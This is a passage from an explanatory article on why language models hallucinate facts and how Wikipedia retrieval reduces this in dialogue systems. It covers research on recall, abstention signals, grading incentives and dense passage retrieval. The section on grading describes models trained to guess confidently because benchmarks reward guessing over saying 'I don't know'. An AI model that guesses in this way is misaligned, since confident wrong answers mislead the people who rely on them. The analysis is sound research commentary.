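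The formula is motivated by the idea that facts stored in a model interfere with one another. A fact that occurs more often in training has a stronger signal, and a larger model has more dimensions and so less noise from other facts. If recall depends on the ratio of signal to noise, the logarithm of that ratio is a sum of two terms, one for frequency and one for model size. The data fit this account, but the researchers acknowledge that other explanations could fit too.

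The coefficients come from 16 models of known size in four families. All of them use all their weights for every token. Across these models, the formula explains 60% of the variance in quality. Size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. Within single families, size explains 74–94% of the variance in average quality, but some families had only three models. Much of the remaining variation comes from differences in training. Two models with the same number of weights could differ in quality by as much as 0.23.

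When recall fails, a model may repeat the same titles and names. Of the nine political science references from the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion weights, eight were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. An 8-billion-weight Qwen model used the surname Smith for authors in all 24 topics. Larger models recalled more obscure papers. The papers that the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-weight version.

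These results are about citations, and it is unknown how well the formula applies to conversation. The researchers also couldn't see the training data, so they used catalogue counts as a proxy. A model asked for any ten references can give the ones it recalls best, but in a chat about Elvis, the person chooses which fact to ask about. A dialogue model may therefore score lower on equally rare topics.

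### When a common fact overshadows a rare one

A fact can also fail because a more common one competes with it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked OLMo, a model with public training data, for outstanding female AI scientists. Its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. In the training data, the researchers counted 431 mentions that paired AI scientists with men and none that paired them with women. They use the term overshadowing for cases like this, in which

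p(answer | AI scientist, female) ≈ p(answer | AI scientist)

so that the word "female" has almost no effect on the answer.

To control the imbalance, they fine-tuned models on two kinds of invented facts, with 10 to 100 times as many of one kind as the other. They calculated a relative error rate by dividing how often a model gave the common answer to the rarer question by how often it gave that answer where it was correct. For questions about dates, this rate rose from 46% to 71% in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, and from 17% to 26% in a much smaller model.

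In their 2025 work, which the previous section introduced, Zhang and colleagues fitted formulas to these errors. The relative error rate R follows

R = α log(P/P₀)

where P is now the relative popularity of the two kinds of fact, and α and P₀ are constants. A rise in the imbalance from 10:1 to 20:1 therefore adds as much error as a rise from 50:1 to 100:1. Formulas of the same shape hold for relative length, which is the length of the prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it, and for model size. The request for a famous singer in North Korea, for example, has a relative length of 7. The researchers fitted the formulas to models trained on artificial data, then predicted error rates for models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, with an average error of 8%.

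The result for size seems to contradict Smith and colleagues, who found that larger models recall better. This is partly because the two groups counted different things. The relative error rate includes only wrong answers that belong to the more common fact, so a small model that answers at random does well on it. A larger model could recall more facts overall and still give the common answer more often when it fails.

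That can't be the whole explanation. On artificial data with a 100:1 imbalance, the Llama model gave the common answer to the rarer question just as often as to the common one, so it really had failed to use the rarer facts. But in this data every rare fact competes with a nearly identical one that is 100 times as common, which is unusual in real text. The effect of size is also less certain than the other two. In the 2024 experiments, the average error rate in the Pythia family rose only from 77% to 82% between 160 million and 2.8 billion weights, and at 100:1 the largest Pythia model did slightly better than the smallest. Much of the apparent effect comes from comparing Pythia with larger models from other families, and no model in either paper's controlled experiments had more than 13 billion weights.

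If common facts displace rare ones, a model's wrong answers should tend to be more famous than the right ones. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Popular but Wrong* with questions about film directors, song performers and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. When ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) was wrong, it named a more popular entity than the right one in about 40–70% of cases, depending on the subject. For five open models, the range was 44–79%.

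These figures are less striking than they seem, because if wrong and right names came at random from the same pool, about half of the wrong ones would be more popular. Only the basketball results are clearly above that, at 69–79% for the open models. On these questions, ChatGPT's typical wrong city was much better known than the right one, and it repeatedly gave the same cities. For films, which it got right 94% of the time, its typical wrong director was less well known than the real one. These models seem to guess famous names in areas where they recall little, rather than whenever they make an error.

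### Encoded but not recalled

A wrong answer about a rare fact doesn't show whether the fact is missing from the model's weights or the model failed to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests for each separately. The study used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected over 4 million answers from 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

To test encoding, the researchers gave a model about 100 words from the opening of the Wikipedia article, stopping just before the fact. In one task the model continued the text, and in the other it answered a question about what came next. It attempted each task eight times with thinking turned off, and the researchers counted the fact as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on at least one task. Text that closely resembles the training data should give the model its best chance of producing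 whatever it has stored.

The researchers tested recall by asking about the same fact without the article. For example, to test whether the model knew that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, they asked where Oasis first played and, in reverse, which band first played at the Boardwalk. They worded each question two ways. They counted a fact as recalled only if the model was right more than half the time on all four questions.

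GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of them without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. Google's open Gemma 3 models, which are smaller, failed to encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion weights and 23% at 27 billion. As these models grew, a larger share of their errors concerned facts they had encoded.

Rare facts, meaning those from the 20% of pages with the fewest views, were mostly encoded too. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show where the difference arises:

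| | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Recalled without thinking, out of those encoded | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Recalled with thinking, out of those encoded | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

About 35% of the rare facts were encoded but not recalled without thinking, and only 5.5% were not encoded. This changes the interpretation of the 2022 results, at least for the largest models. Frequency still predicts failure, but mostly because models struggle to recall rare facts they have encoded.

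Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from how the two were defined. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on one of two tasks with a long hint, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions without a hint. Someone who asks only the direct question will usually get a correct answer more often than the overall figure suggests. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when tested only on direct questions, and 74% when tested only on reverse ones. But the definitions can't explain why models do so much worse on rare facts than on popular ones in the same tests. The multiple-choice results are also evidence that the missing answers are in the weights. When the right answer was among the options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognise answers that they couldn't produce.

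The most important limit is that the facts come from Wikipedia, which is prominent in training data and whose little-read pages still cover subjects that someone considered notable. The researchers also used web searches to discard ambiguous questions, which probably favoured well-documented facts. A model that encodes 95% of these facts may encode a much smaller share of the facts about a local business or a minor academic. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude that failures on rare, specialist and cultural knowledge persist as models grow, and that researchers still understand these failures poorly.

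### Thinking as an aid to recall

Thinking helps with these questions, which is surprising because nobody can work out by logic where Oasis first played. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. If thinking mainly helped models make better guesses, the two figures should be closer. Calderon and colleagues also checked whether thinking just produced more varied answers, one of which might be right by luck, but the answers became more consistent.

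*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons for the improvement. The extra tokens give the model more computation before it has to answer, whatever they contain. The model also writes down related facts, which then act as cues. In the Oasis case, a few sentences about the band's early days in Manchester would make the input more like the kind of text in which the fact originally appeared. Relying on these cues is risky because they also come from parametric memory. When a model invented some of them, its final answer was more likely to be false. Choosing reasoning without invented facts improved accuracy.

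Models don't make full use of this by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four models that already think before answering recalled more when told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. Training that rewarded correct answers to factual questions improved recall further. Some of the remaining recall failures can therefore probably be avoided without a larger model or a search.

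### The limit on what weights can hold

The opposing argument is based on limited storage. However good its recall, a model can't recall what its weights don't contain, and a fixed number of weights can hold only a limited amount of information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this limit in bits. A choice among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so a choice between two takes one bit. They trained models on biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. A birthplace drawn from 200 cities, for example, takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. Each person's details take about 48 bits in total, not counting the name.

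The models stored about 2 bits per weight across many sizes and designs, so each biography took up the capacity of about 24 weights. A model with 7 billion weights could in theory hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the contents of English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a higher estimate of 3.6 bits per weight, and another estimate that memorising everything in Wikidata would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

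For rare facts, a model's practical capacity is much lower than the theoretical 2 bits per weight, so even a model large enough in theory to store Wikipedia may need to retrieve passages from it. At 2 bits per weight, BLOOM's 176 billion weights could hold the encyclopedia many times over, yet it failed on most questions about rare facts. The models reached 2 bits only when training presented each fact 1,000 times. With 100 presentations, they stored 1 bit per weight. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless filler, the capacity for facts presented 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Adding a marker to the useful text, like the name of a website at the start of each of its pages, reduced that loss to a factor of 2. Most of the web is closer to the filler than to an encyclopedia, and many of the facts in Kandpal and colleagues' questions occurred in fewer than 100 documents.

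Looking a fact up avoids the limit, because the fact is in the collection and not in the weights. *T1* (2025) proves a result of this kind for checking whether a + b = c. A model that has to memorise which sums are correct must store an amount of information that grows at least with the cube of the range of numbers. If the model can call a calculator, it needs to memorise nothing about the sums. No short program generates facts the way one generates sums, but the same reasoning should apply to a reliable search. The collection can then grow without the model growing, provided the model can find the right document and read it correctly. The 10% of answers spoiled in Mallen and colleagues' study show that neither is guaranteed.

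### What this implies for retrieval

If facts are missing from the weights, a system needs retrieval or a larger model, and more thinking won't help much. Missing facts were probably the main problem for the dialogue models of 2021. The smallest Gemma 3 failed to encode most of the Wikipedia facts, and BART has less than half as many weights.

If facts are encoded but hard to recall, retrieval is one remedy among several. Calderon and colleagues expect future gains to come from training and thinking that make better use of what models already store. Such gains could make many searches for well-documented facts unnecessary, but they would not help with events after training or the many subjects that no encyclopedia covers. A retrieved passage helps whether or not the weights contain the answer, because it puts the answer in the input.

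Thinking also takes computation and slows down a chat. The strongest models could recall between 10% and 20% of the facts only with thinking, so a system that always answers immediately would miss these. Thinking every time would waste time and computation on most of the other facts. To choose well between answering immediately, thinking and searching, a model would have to judge beforehand whether it is about to recall a fact or make one up.

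## Why the model answers instead of saying it does not know

A model that can't recall a fact hallucinates only if it answers anyway. To abstain, or reply "I don't know," it needs an internal signal that the fact is missing, and that signal must be strong enough to change the reply. Since 2024, several groups have found such signals in models that still make things up.

### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

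In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal of this kind in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the versions with 2 and 9 billion weights for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the cases in between.

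To find out what differed inside the model, they used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that break a model's internal vector into a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is active for some inputs and inactive for the rest. For every direction, the researchers calculated

separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

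They then ranked the directions by their lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the highest, so that it had to work for cities and songs as well as for players. Reversing the subtraction gave them a direction for unknown entities. "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activate the known direction, while the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and an invented "Turquoise Submarine" activate the unknown one.

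The researchers next tested whether these directions affect the model's behavior by adding a large multiple of one of them to the model's vector while it processed a question. Without this change, the smaller Gemma chat model declined to answer some of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown direction made it decline almost all of them, and also a question about a well-known basketball player. With the known direction added, it declined slightly less often than the unmodified model, and it invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight Gemma and in a Llama model.

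Ferrando and colleagues found both directions in the base model, which had only learned to predict text, and they also worked in the chat version. Fine-tuning for chat therefore seems to have linked the response "I don't know" to a signal that already existed. The signal probably also affects recall. Some attention components retrieve facts about an entity from its name, and they give the name more weight when the entity is known. Adding the unknown direction reduced that weight even for known entities.

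The signal influences the output less than these experiments might suggest. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

### A familiar name without the fact

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They first gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, and it added "Pickleball". This is a reasonable prediction, since sentences that begin this way nearly always end with a sport. When they asked the assistant the same thing as a question, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a person.

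When the model acts as an assistant, a group of internal signals for "can't answer" seems to be active by default. Signals for known entities switch them off. The name "Michael Jordan" triggers the known-entity signals, so the model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport he plays. When researchers artificially activated the same signals for Michael Batkin, a name the model didn't recognize, it named a seemingly random sport.

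This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that other people wrote. This is a borrowed fact, like "Love Me Do". Some of the known-entity signals were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, so the model may be less likely to make up an answer about an obscure name than about a half-familiar one.

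Lindsey and colleagues caution that this account may be incomplete. Their method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Activating the signals for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the mechanism must have other parts. The mechanism also depends on training an assistant to decline, and nothing in the training that Shuster and colleagues describe would have taught BART to decline by default.

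Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how often the signals fail, in ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They looked at each model's scores for the first token of its reply and calculated

margin = best score of a token that starts an answer − best score of a token that starts an abstention

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering, and its sign matched the model's behaviour in 97.6% of cases. Unanswerable questions had lower margins on average, so the models did contain information about which questions they couldn't answer. But the margin was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

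The components that push the model towards answering tend to act in earlier layers. Those that push it towards abstaining act later, often too weakly to overcome the earlier push towards answering. Strengthening the abstention components even a thousandfold hardly reduced how many unanswerable questions the model answered.

Nguyen and colleagues got the 27% using questions that have no definite answer and questions about a text that doesn't contain the answer, so it isn't an estimate for obscure biographical facts. A question about an ordinary fact that the model never learned may look more answerable than either kind.

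### A lower bound from facts seen once

Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his co-authors asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), argues that a model trained only to predict text will make errors like this even if its training text contains no false statements.

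Birthdays suit the argument because they follow no pattern, so a model that has learned a thousand of them can still only guess at one that its training text never mentioned. A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how often someone will ask about such a birthday. The chance that the next item from a source is new is roughly the share of items so far that have occurred exactly once.

Suppose a text states ten birthdays: Albert Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two other people once each. Two of the ten statements are about people whose birthdays appear only once, so about 20% of further statements from the same source should concern someone new. For these new people, the model can only guess among 365 dates. The proof holds even if the model remembers every birthday it has read, including those it read once, because the guaranteed errors come from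 birthdays it never read. The birthdays stated once are used only to estimate how many unread ones there are.

The exact result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of statements in the training text and s is the share of them that are the only one about their subject. The number of possible wrong answers to a question is w, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with N in it allows for chance, and δ measures miscalibration. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the formula gives:

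| Birthday statements in the training text | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | None (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |

If 20% of the facts in a very large collection appear only once, the theorem guarantees an error rate of roughly 20% or more. For small collections it guarantees a much lower minimum or none at all, though people often quote the result as a simple rule that applies at any size.

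The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way and is chosen at random, independently of all the others. It also assumes that the training text contains only true statements and abstentions, and that people ask about each subject as often as the text mentions it. Real text contains errors and many ways to word a fact, which should raise a model's error rate. But many real facts, unlike birthdays, are partly predictable. For example, a model can often infer someone's native language from their nationality without having read what it is, so the bound is of little use for such facts.

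The theorem's most important assumption is about calibration. When a calibrated forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. In the theorem, δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates as fairly likely and the total probability of those same statements in the training text. A model that always abstained would make no errors, but it would predict text full of birthdays very badly, and δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary training on text pushes δ towards zero, because whenever δ isn't zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

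The bound therefore applies to base models. Further training can break their calibration, and the bound need not hold for a finished assistant that abstains. Kalai and colleagues give the trivial example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film records at a time, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of training records that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose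 from about 0 to about 50%. That is half the rise the simple rule predicts, but miscalibration, which the theorem subtracts, also grew.

Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating a small part of the training examples, sometimes only 5%. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. In effect, the models became overconfident about facts they had learned well and gave less probability to invented ones.

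### Grading that rewards a guess

Even if further training can teach models to abstain, finished assistants still guess a lot. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, compared with zero for abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same of four other well-known benchmarks. A company that wants its model to rank highly on such tests has a reason to train it to guess.

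The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has probability c of being right, its expected score is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if c is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. At 60% confidence, answering would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. At 80%, it would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should answer. Under ordinary grading, it should answer in both cases. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) is a newer version of the argument.

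The argument shows that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that better grading can't solve the problem because a language model can't detect when a statement lacks a basis. On this view, the model can learn to produce "I don't know" in contexts similar to those where the phrase appeared in its training data, but it can't tell when abstaining is appropriate.

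The strong form of the objection is hard to reconcile with the experiments on Gemma and Claude, which found internal signals that distinguished known from unknown entities and affected whether the model answered. A weaker form still holds, because those signals mostly track whether a name is familiar. The Karpathy example shows that a model can go wrong when it recognizes the name but lacks the fact, so rewarding abstention can only work as well as the model's internal signal of what it knows.

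### What dialogue training and random sampling add

The conversations that dialogue models learn from also encourage unsupported statements, because they contain many of them. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) audited the wizards' replies in *Wizard of Wikipedia*. Two linguists compared 200 replies with the Wikipedia text behind them and judged 19.7% wholly unsupported and 42.3% partly unsupported, 62% in all. Crowdworkers who checked 4,000 replies put the total at 74.4%.

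These aren't error rates, since an unsupported reply can be true. About half of the unsupported replies expressed opinions, feelings or personal experience, like the remark about the grandfather in Memphis. The model that claimed to have a Kindle was trained on replies like these.

Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on these conversations and gave them the relevant Wikipedia text. The linguists judged at least part of the reply unsupported in 81.2% of GPT-2's replies and 68.5% of those from DoHA, a model that builds on BART. GPT-2 clearly did worse than the human wizards, but the difference between DoHA and the wizards is small enough to be chance in a sample of 200. The third model, CTRL, had extra training to stick to the text, and only 36.0% of its replies were unsupported. Another 42.0% were supported but uncooperative, mostly because the model copied the Wikipedia text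 with little regard for the conversation.

How a model picks tokens also affects how often it states something false. Beam search keeps several partial replies and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Nucleus sampling makes replies more varied by drawing each token at random from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold p.

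Suppose a model gives 1977 a probability of 60% as Thierry Henry's birth year and eight wrong years 5% each, and that each year is a single token. Beam search would normally choose 1977. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 draws from 1977 and six of the wrong years, so it picks a wrong year a third of the time. With p = 0.3, it always picks 1977.

Shuster and colleagues compared these methods using BART on seen topics:

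| Method | Knowledge F1 without retrieval | Knowledge F1 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 17.6 | 26.5 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.3 | 16.0 | 24.0 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 13.6 | 19.3 |

Part of the drop at p = 0.9 comes from worse replies overall, since ordinary F1 without retrieval also fell, from 20.9 to 17.1. At p = 0.3, ordinary F1 was almost unchanged at 20.6, but Knowledge F1 had already fallen by 1.6 points. Shuster and colleagues take this as a sign that sampling can keep replies fluent while increasing hallucination. Beam search does not help when the most likely answer is wrong, as in the two-singer example when the keys overlap by 0.3.

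### What abstention costs

In principle, a model could avoid hallucination without retrieval by saying it does not know whenever it can't recall a fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

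The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, had an accuracy only 2 points lower than o4-mini's and an error rate 49 points lower. That makes it much better for anyone who would act on the answers, though o4-mini would rank higher on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. Even so, more than half of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini gave were wrong. The two models also differ in more than how often they abstain, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much abstaining lowers accuracy.

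Newer models don't always abstain more. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, correctly answered a record 57% of the questions on a knowledge test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times in ten, so it abstained on at most about 5% of all questions.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports on models rewarded during training for saying "I don't know." Moderate rewards cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. *I-CALM* (2026) states the rewards and penalties in the prompt, much as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests, and does not change the model's weights.

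How many answers a system loses by abstaining depends on how well it separates the questions it can answer from the rest. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the components that push their models towards answering or abstaining. The classifier chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than a choice based on the models' own margins, and it cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. Models therefore lose some answers because they make poor use of signals they already contain.

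A chat model can abstain without saying "I don't know", which would be an odd reply to the many messages that aren't questions. If it can't recall a song title, it could say that it likes Elvis's early records and leave out the title and year. Kalai and colleagues mention omitting details as one way to express uncertainty. But the wizard's job was to inform the apprentice, and a model in that role would often have little to say if it left out every detail it was unsure of.

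Retrieval can supply a missing detail, but abstention can't. A model that abstains also omits facts it has encoded but fails to recall at that moment, which a retrieved passage could still provide. A dialogue model as small as BART had few obscure facts to recall, so if it had abstained reliably, it would have provided very little information about most topics.

Saying "I don't know" is still useful in a system that retrieves, because a search can fail. Kalai and colleagues point out that their argument about grading applies equally to models that can search. If the search finds nothing useful, the model must again either guess or abstain, and right-or-wrong grading still favours guessing.

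## How a Wikipedia passage is found for a conversation

Wikipedia is too long to give a model before every reply, so a component called the retriever picks a few passages that seem to fit the conversation. The generator, the language model that writes the reply, works from those passages. The main retriever in Shuster and colleagues' dialogue systems came from research on question answering. It compares texts by the dot products of their vectors, as an associative memory compares keys, and like such a memory, it can confuse similar entities.

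### Matching words

The older way to search a collection is to look for shared words. A method called TF-IDF gives each word that a query shares with a passage the weight

count in the passage × log(N / n)

where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. The passage's score is the sum of these weights, so rare words matter most. Suppose that a collection has 21 million passages, and that "who" occurs in 5 million of them and the name "Thoros" in 20. With logarithms to base 10, one match on "who" adds 0.6 to a passage's score and one match on "Thoros" adds 6.0. BM25, a refinement of the same idea, limits the effect of repeated words and long passages. The search program that supplied the human wizards in *Wizard of Wikipedia* used TF-IDF.

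Word matching takes little computation and is good at finding rare names, but it fails when the query and the passage use different words for the same thing. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" The answer is in a passage about Sala Baker, an actor known for playing the villain Sauron, but that passage doesn't contain the words "bad guy".

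### Two encoders and a dot product

Dense Passage Retrieval, or DPR, replaces word counts with vectors that a network learns. It has two encoders, one for questions and one for passages. Both start as copies of BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors instead of writing more text. Each encoder reduces its input to a single vector of 768 numbers, and the score of a passage p for a question q is

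score(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

where E_Q and E_P are the two encoders. If training has given "bad guy" and "villain" similar effects on these vectors, the passage about Baker can score highly without sharing the words.

A single network that processed the question and the passage together could score the match more accurately, but it would have to run on every passage in Wikipedia for each question. With separate encoders, the passage vectors don't depend on the question, so the researchers can compute them once and store them. When a question arrives, only the question encoder has to run.

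### Training with wrong passages

The encoders learn from questions that each come with a passage containing the answer. Many of these are real Google searches that people have matched to Wikipedia text. Training also needs wrong passages, because otherwise the encoders could succeed by giving every pair a high score. If the right passage scores s₊ and the wrong ones score s₁ to sₙ, training reduces the loss

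loss = −log [ e^s₊ / (e^s₊ + e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ) ]

The fraction is the right passage's share of the total, and the loss falls to zero as that share approaches 1. For example, if the right passage scores 5 and two wrong ones score 4 and 1, the share is 72% and the loss is 0.33. Lowering the closer competitor from 4 to 2 cuts the loss to 0.07, while lowering the other from 1 to −1 cuts it only to 0.32. The model therefore learns mostly from wrong passages that look right, and little from random passages about unrelated subjects.

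Karpukhin and colleagues process 128 questions at a time and use each question's right passage as a wrong one for the other 127. They also add one passage per question that BM25 ranks highly although it doesn't contain the answer. All 128 questions share these added passages, so each question has 255 wrong passages. With the added passages, DPR had a passage containing the answer among its top five for 65.8% of questions in a development set, compared with 55.8% without them.

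DPR beat BM25 after training on only 1,000 questions. With the full training set, DPR's top 20 passages included the answer to 78.4% of Google questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, another set of questions, BM25 did better, with 68.8% to DPR's 63.2%. The people who wrote the SQuAD questions had the passage in front of them and tended to reuse its words.

### An index of 21 million vectors

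Karpukhin and colleagues took a December 2018 copy of English Wikipedia, removed tables, lists and information boxes, and split the remaining text into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. They put the article's title in front of each passage because a passage from the middle of an article might not name its subject. Computing the vectors took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors, and building a searchable index from them took another 8.5 hours. An index for word matching takes about half an hour to build.

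Even with stored vectors, computing 21 million dot products per question would be slow. The index therefore links each vector to others close to it, and the search follows these links towards higher scores. This is faster but can miss the best passage. On one server, the system answered 995 questions per second, returning 100 passages for each. BM25 processed 23.7 per second on each processor thread, so the two speeds aren't directly comparable.

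This method needs a lot of memory. At the usual four bytes per number, the vectors alone take up about 65 GB. Shuster, Poff and colleagues give the size of their full index as 81 GB on the project page for their dialogue systems, *Reducing Hallucination in Conversational Agents*. They also offer a compressed version of 2.7 GB, or roughly 130 bytes per passage.

Compression makes replies slightly worse. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the words of the human reply a higher probability. Perplexity rose from 11.75 to 12.54 when they swapped the compressed index into a system trained with the full one, but only to 11.85 when they trained with the compressed index from the start. BART without retrieval scored about 14.8, so the compressed index keeps most of the benefit of retrieval. Even with that index, the system needs about 30 GB of memory and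 a graphics processor with another 16 GB.

### The conversation as a query

DPR's question encoder was trained on short, self-contained questions. A dialogue system has to give it text from a conversation instead, and the simplest choice is the last message. But the last message may not name the person it is about, as in the Elvis conversation.

Shuster and colleagues found that searching with the whole conversation gave higher Knowledge F1 than searching with only the last message. They retrieved five passages and tested two ways of combining them, RAG-Token and RAG-Sequence. On seen topics, using the whole conversation raised the score from 22.3 to 26.0 with RAG-Token and from 23.3 to 27.9 with RAG-Sequence. The gain was smaller on unseen topics. Searching with only the last message still helped, since BART without passages scored only 17.7.

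The researchers also tried searching separately on the last message and on everything before it, so that earlier subjects wouldn't mislead the search. The best version scored 28.0 on seen topics, about the same as RAG-Sequence with a single search. Earlier subjects don't seem to mislead the search much in conversations of about nine turns.

Training on dialogue mattered more. Shuster and colleagues tested the retriever alone by checking how often its top-ranked passage contained the gold knowledge, the sentence the human wizard had used.

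| Retriever | Ranked first, seen topics | In the top five, seen topics | Ranked first, unseen topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR trained on questions only | 5.8% | 13.8% | 4.9% |
| DPR also trained to pick the wizard's sentence | 13.1% | 23.9% | 11.1% |
| First version after training together with the generator | 28.1% | 36.8% | 25.7% |
| The same with a re-ranker | 29.3% | 37.6% | 26.9% |

The increase from 5.8% to 28.1% came from training that needed no labels for the right passage. During this training, the generator computes the probability of the human reply given each retrieved passage, and the retriever's scores determine how much each passage counts. The training algorithm can then make the human reply more probable by raising the scores of the passages that helped. It adjusts only the conversation encoder and leaves the passage vectors unchanged, because changing them would require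 rebuilding the index.

Even after this training, the five passages lacked the wizard's sentence in more than 60% of cases. The problem is smaller than this figure implies, because a remark about Elvis can have many good replies, but a passage about a different song would count as a failure.

Word matching also worked fairly well. With TF-IDF in place of DPR, Knowledge F1 on seen topics was 23.0, and the gain over no retrieval was well over half as large as DPR's. On unseen topics, TF-IDF scored 21.6, about a point below DPR's 22.7. Passage size mattered about as much as the search method. In a test with only the first two paragraphs of each article, Knowledge F1 fell from 27.9 to 23.9 when the researchers stored single sentences instead of passages.

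### Re-ranking a short list

DPR compresses a conversation into one vector before comparing it with any passage. For the Elvis conversation, this vector has to represent his songs, his home and someone's travel plans. A re-ranker then rescores the passages that DPR found, using a slower, more thorough method.

The most successful re-ranker in Shuster and colleagues' experiments was the Poly-encoder. It represents the conversation as several vectors, y₁ to y_m, and combines them differently for each passage. For a passage with vector d, the weight of each conversation vector is

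wᵢ = e^(yᵢ · d) / (e^(y₁ · d) + … + e^(y_m · d))

and the passage's score is

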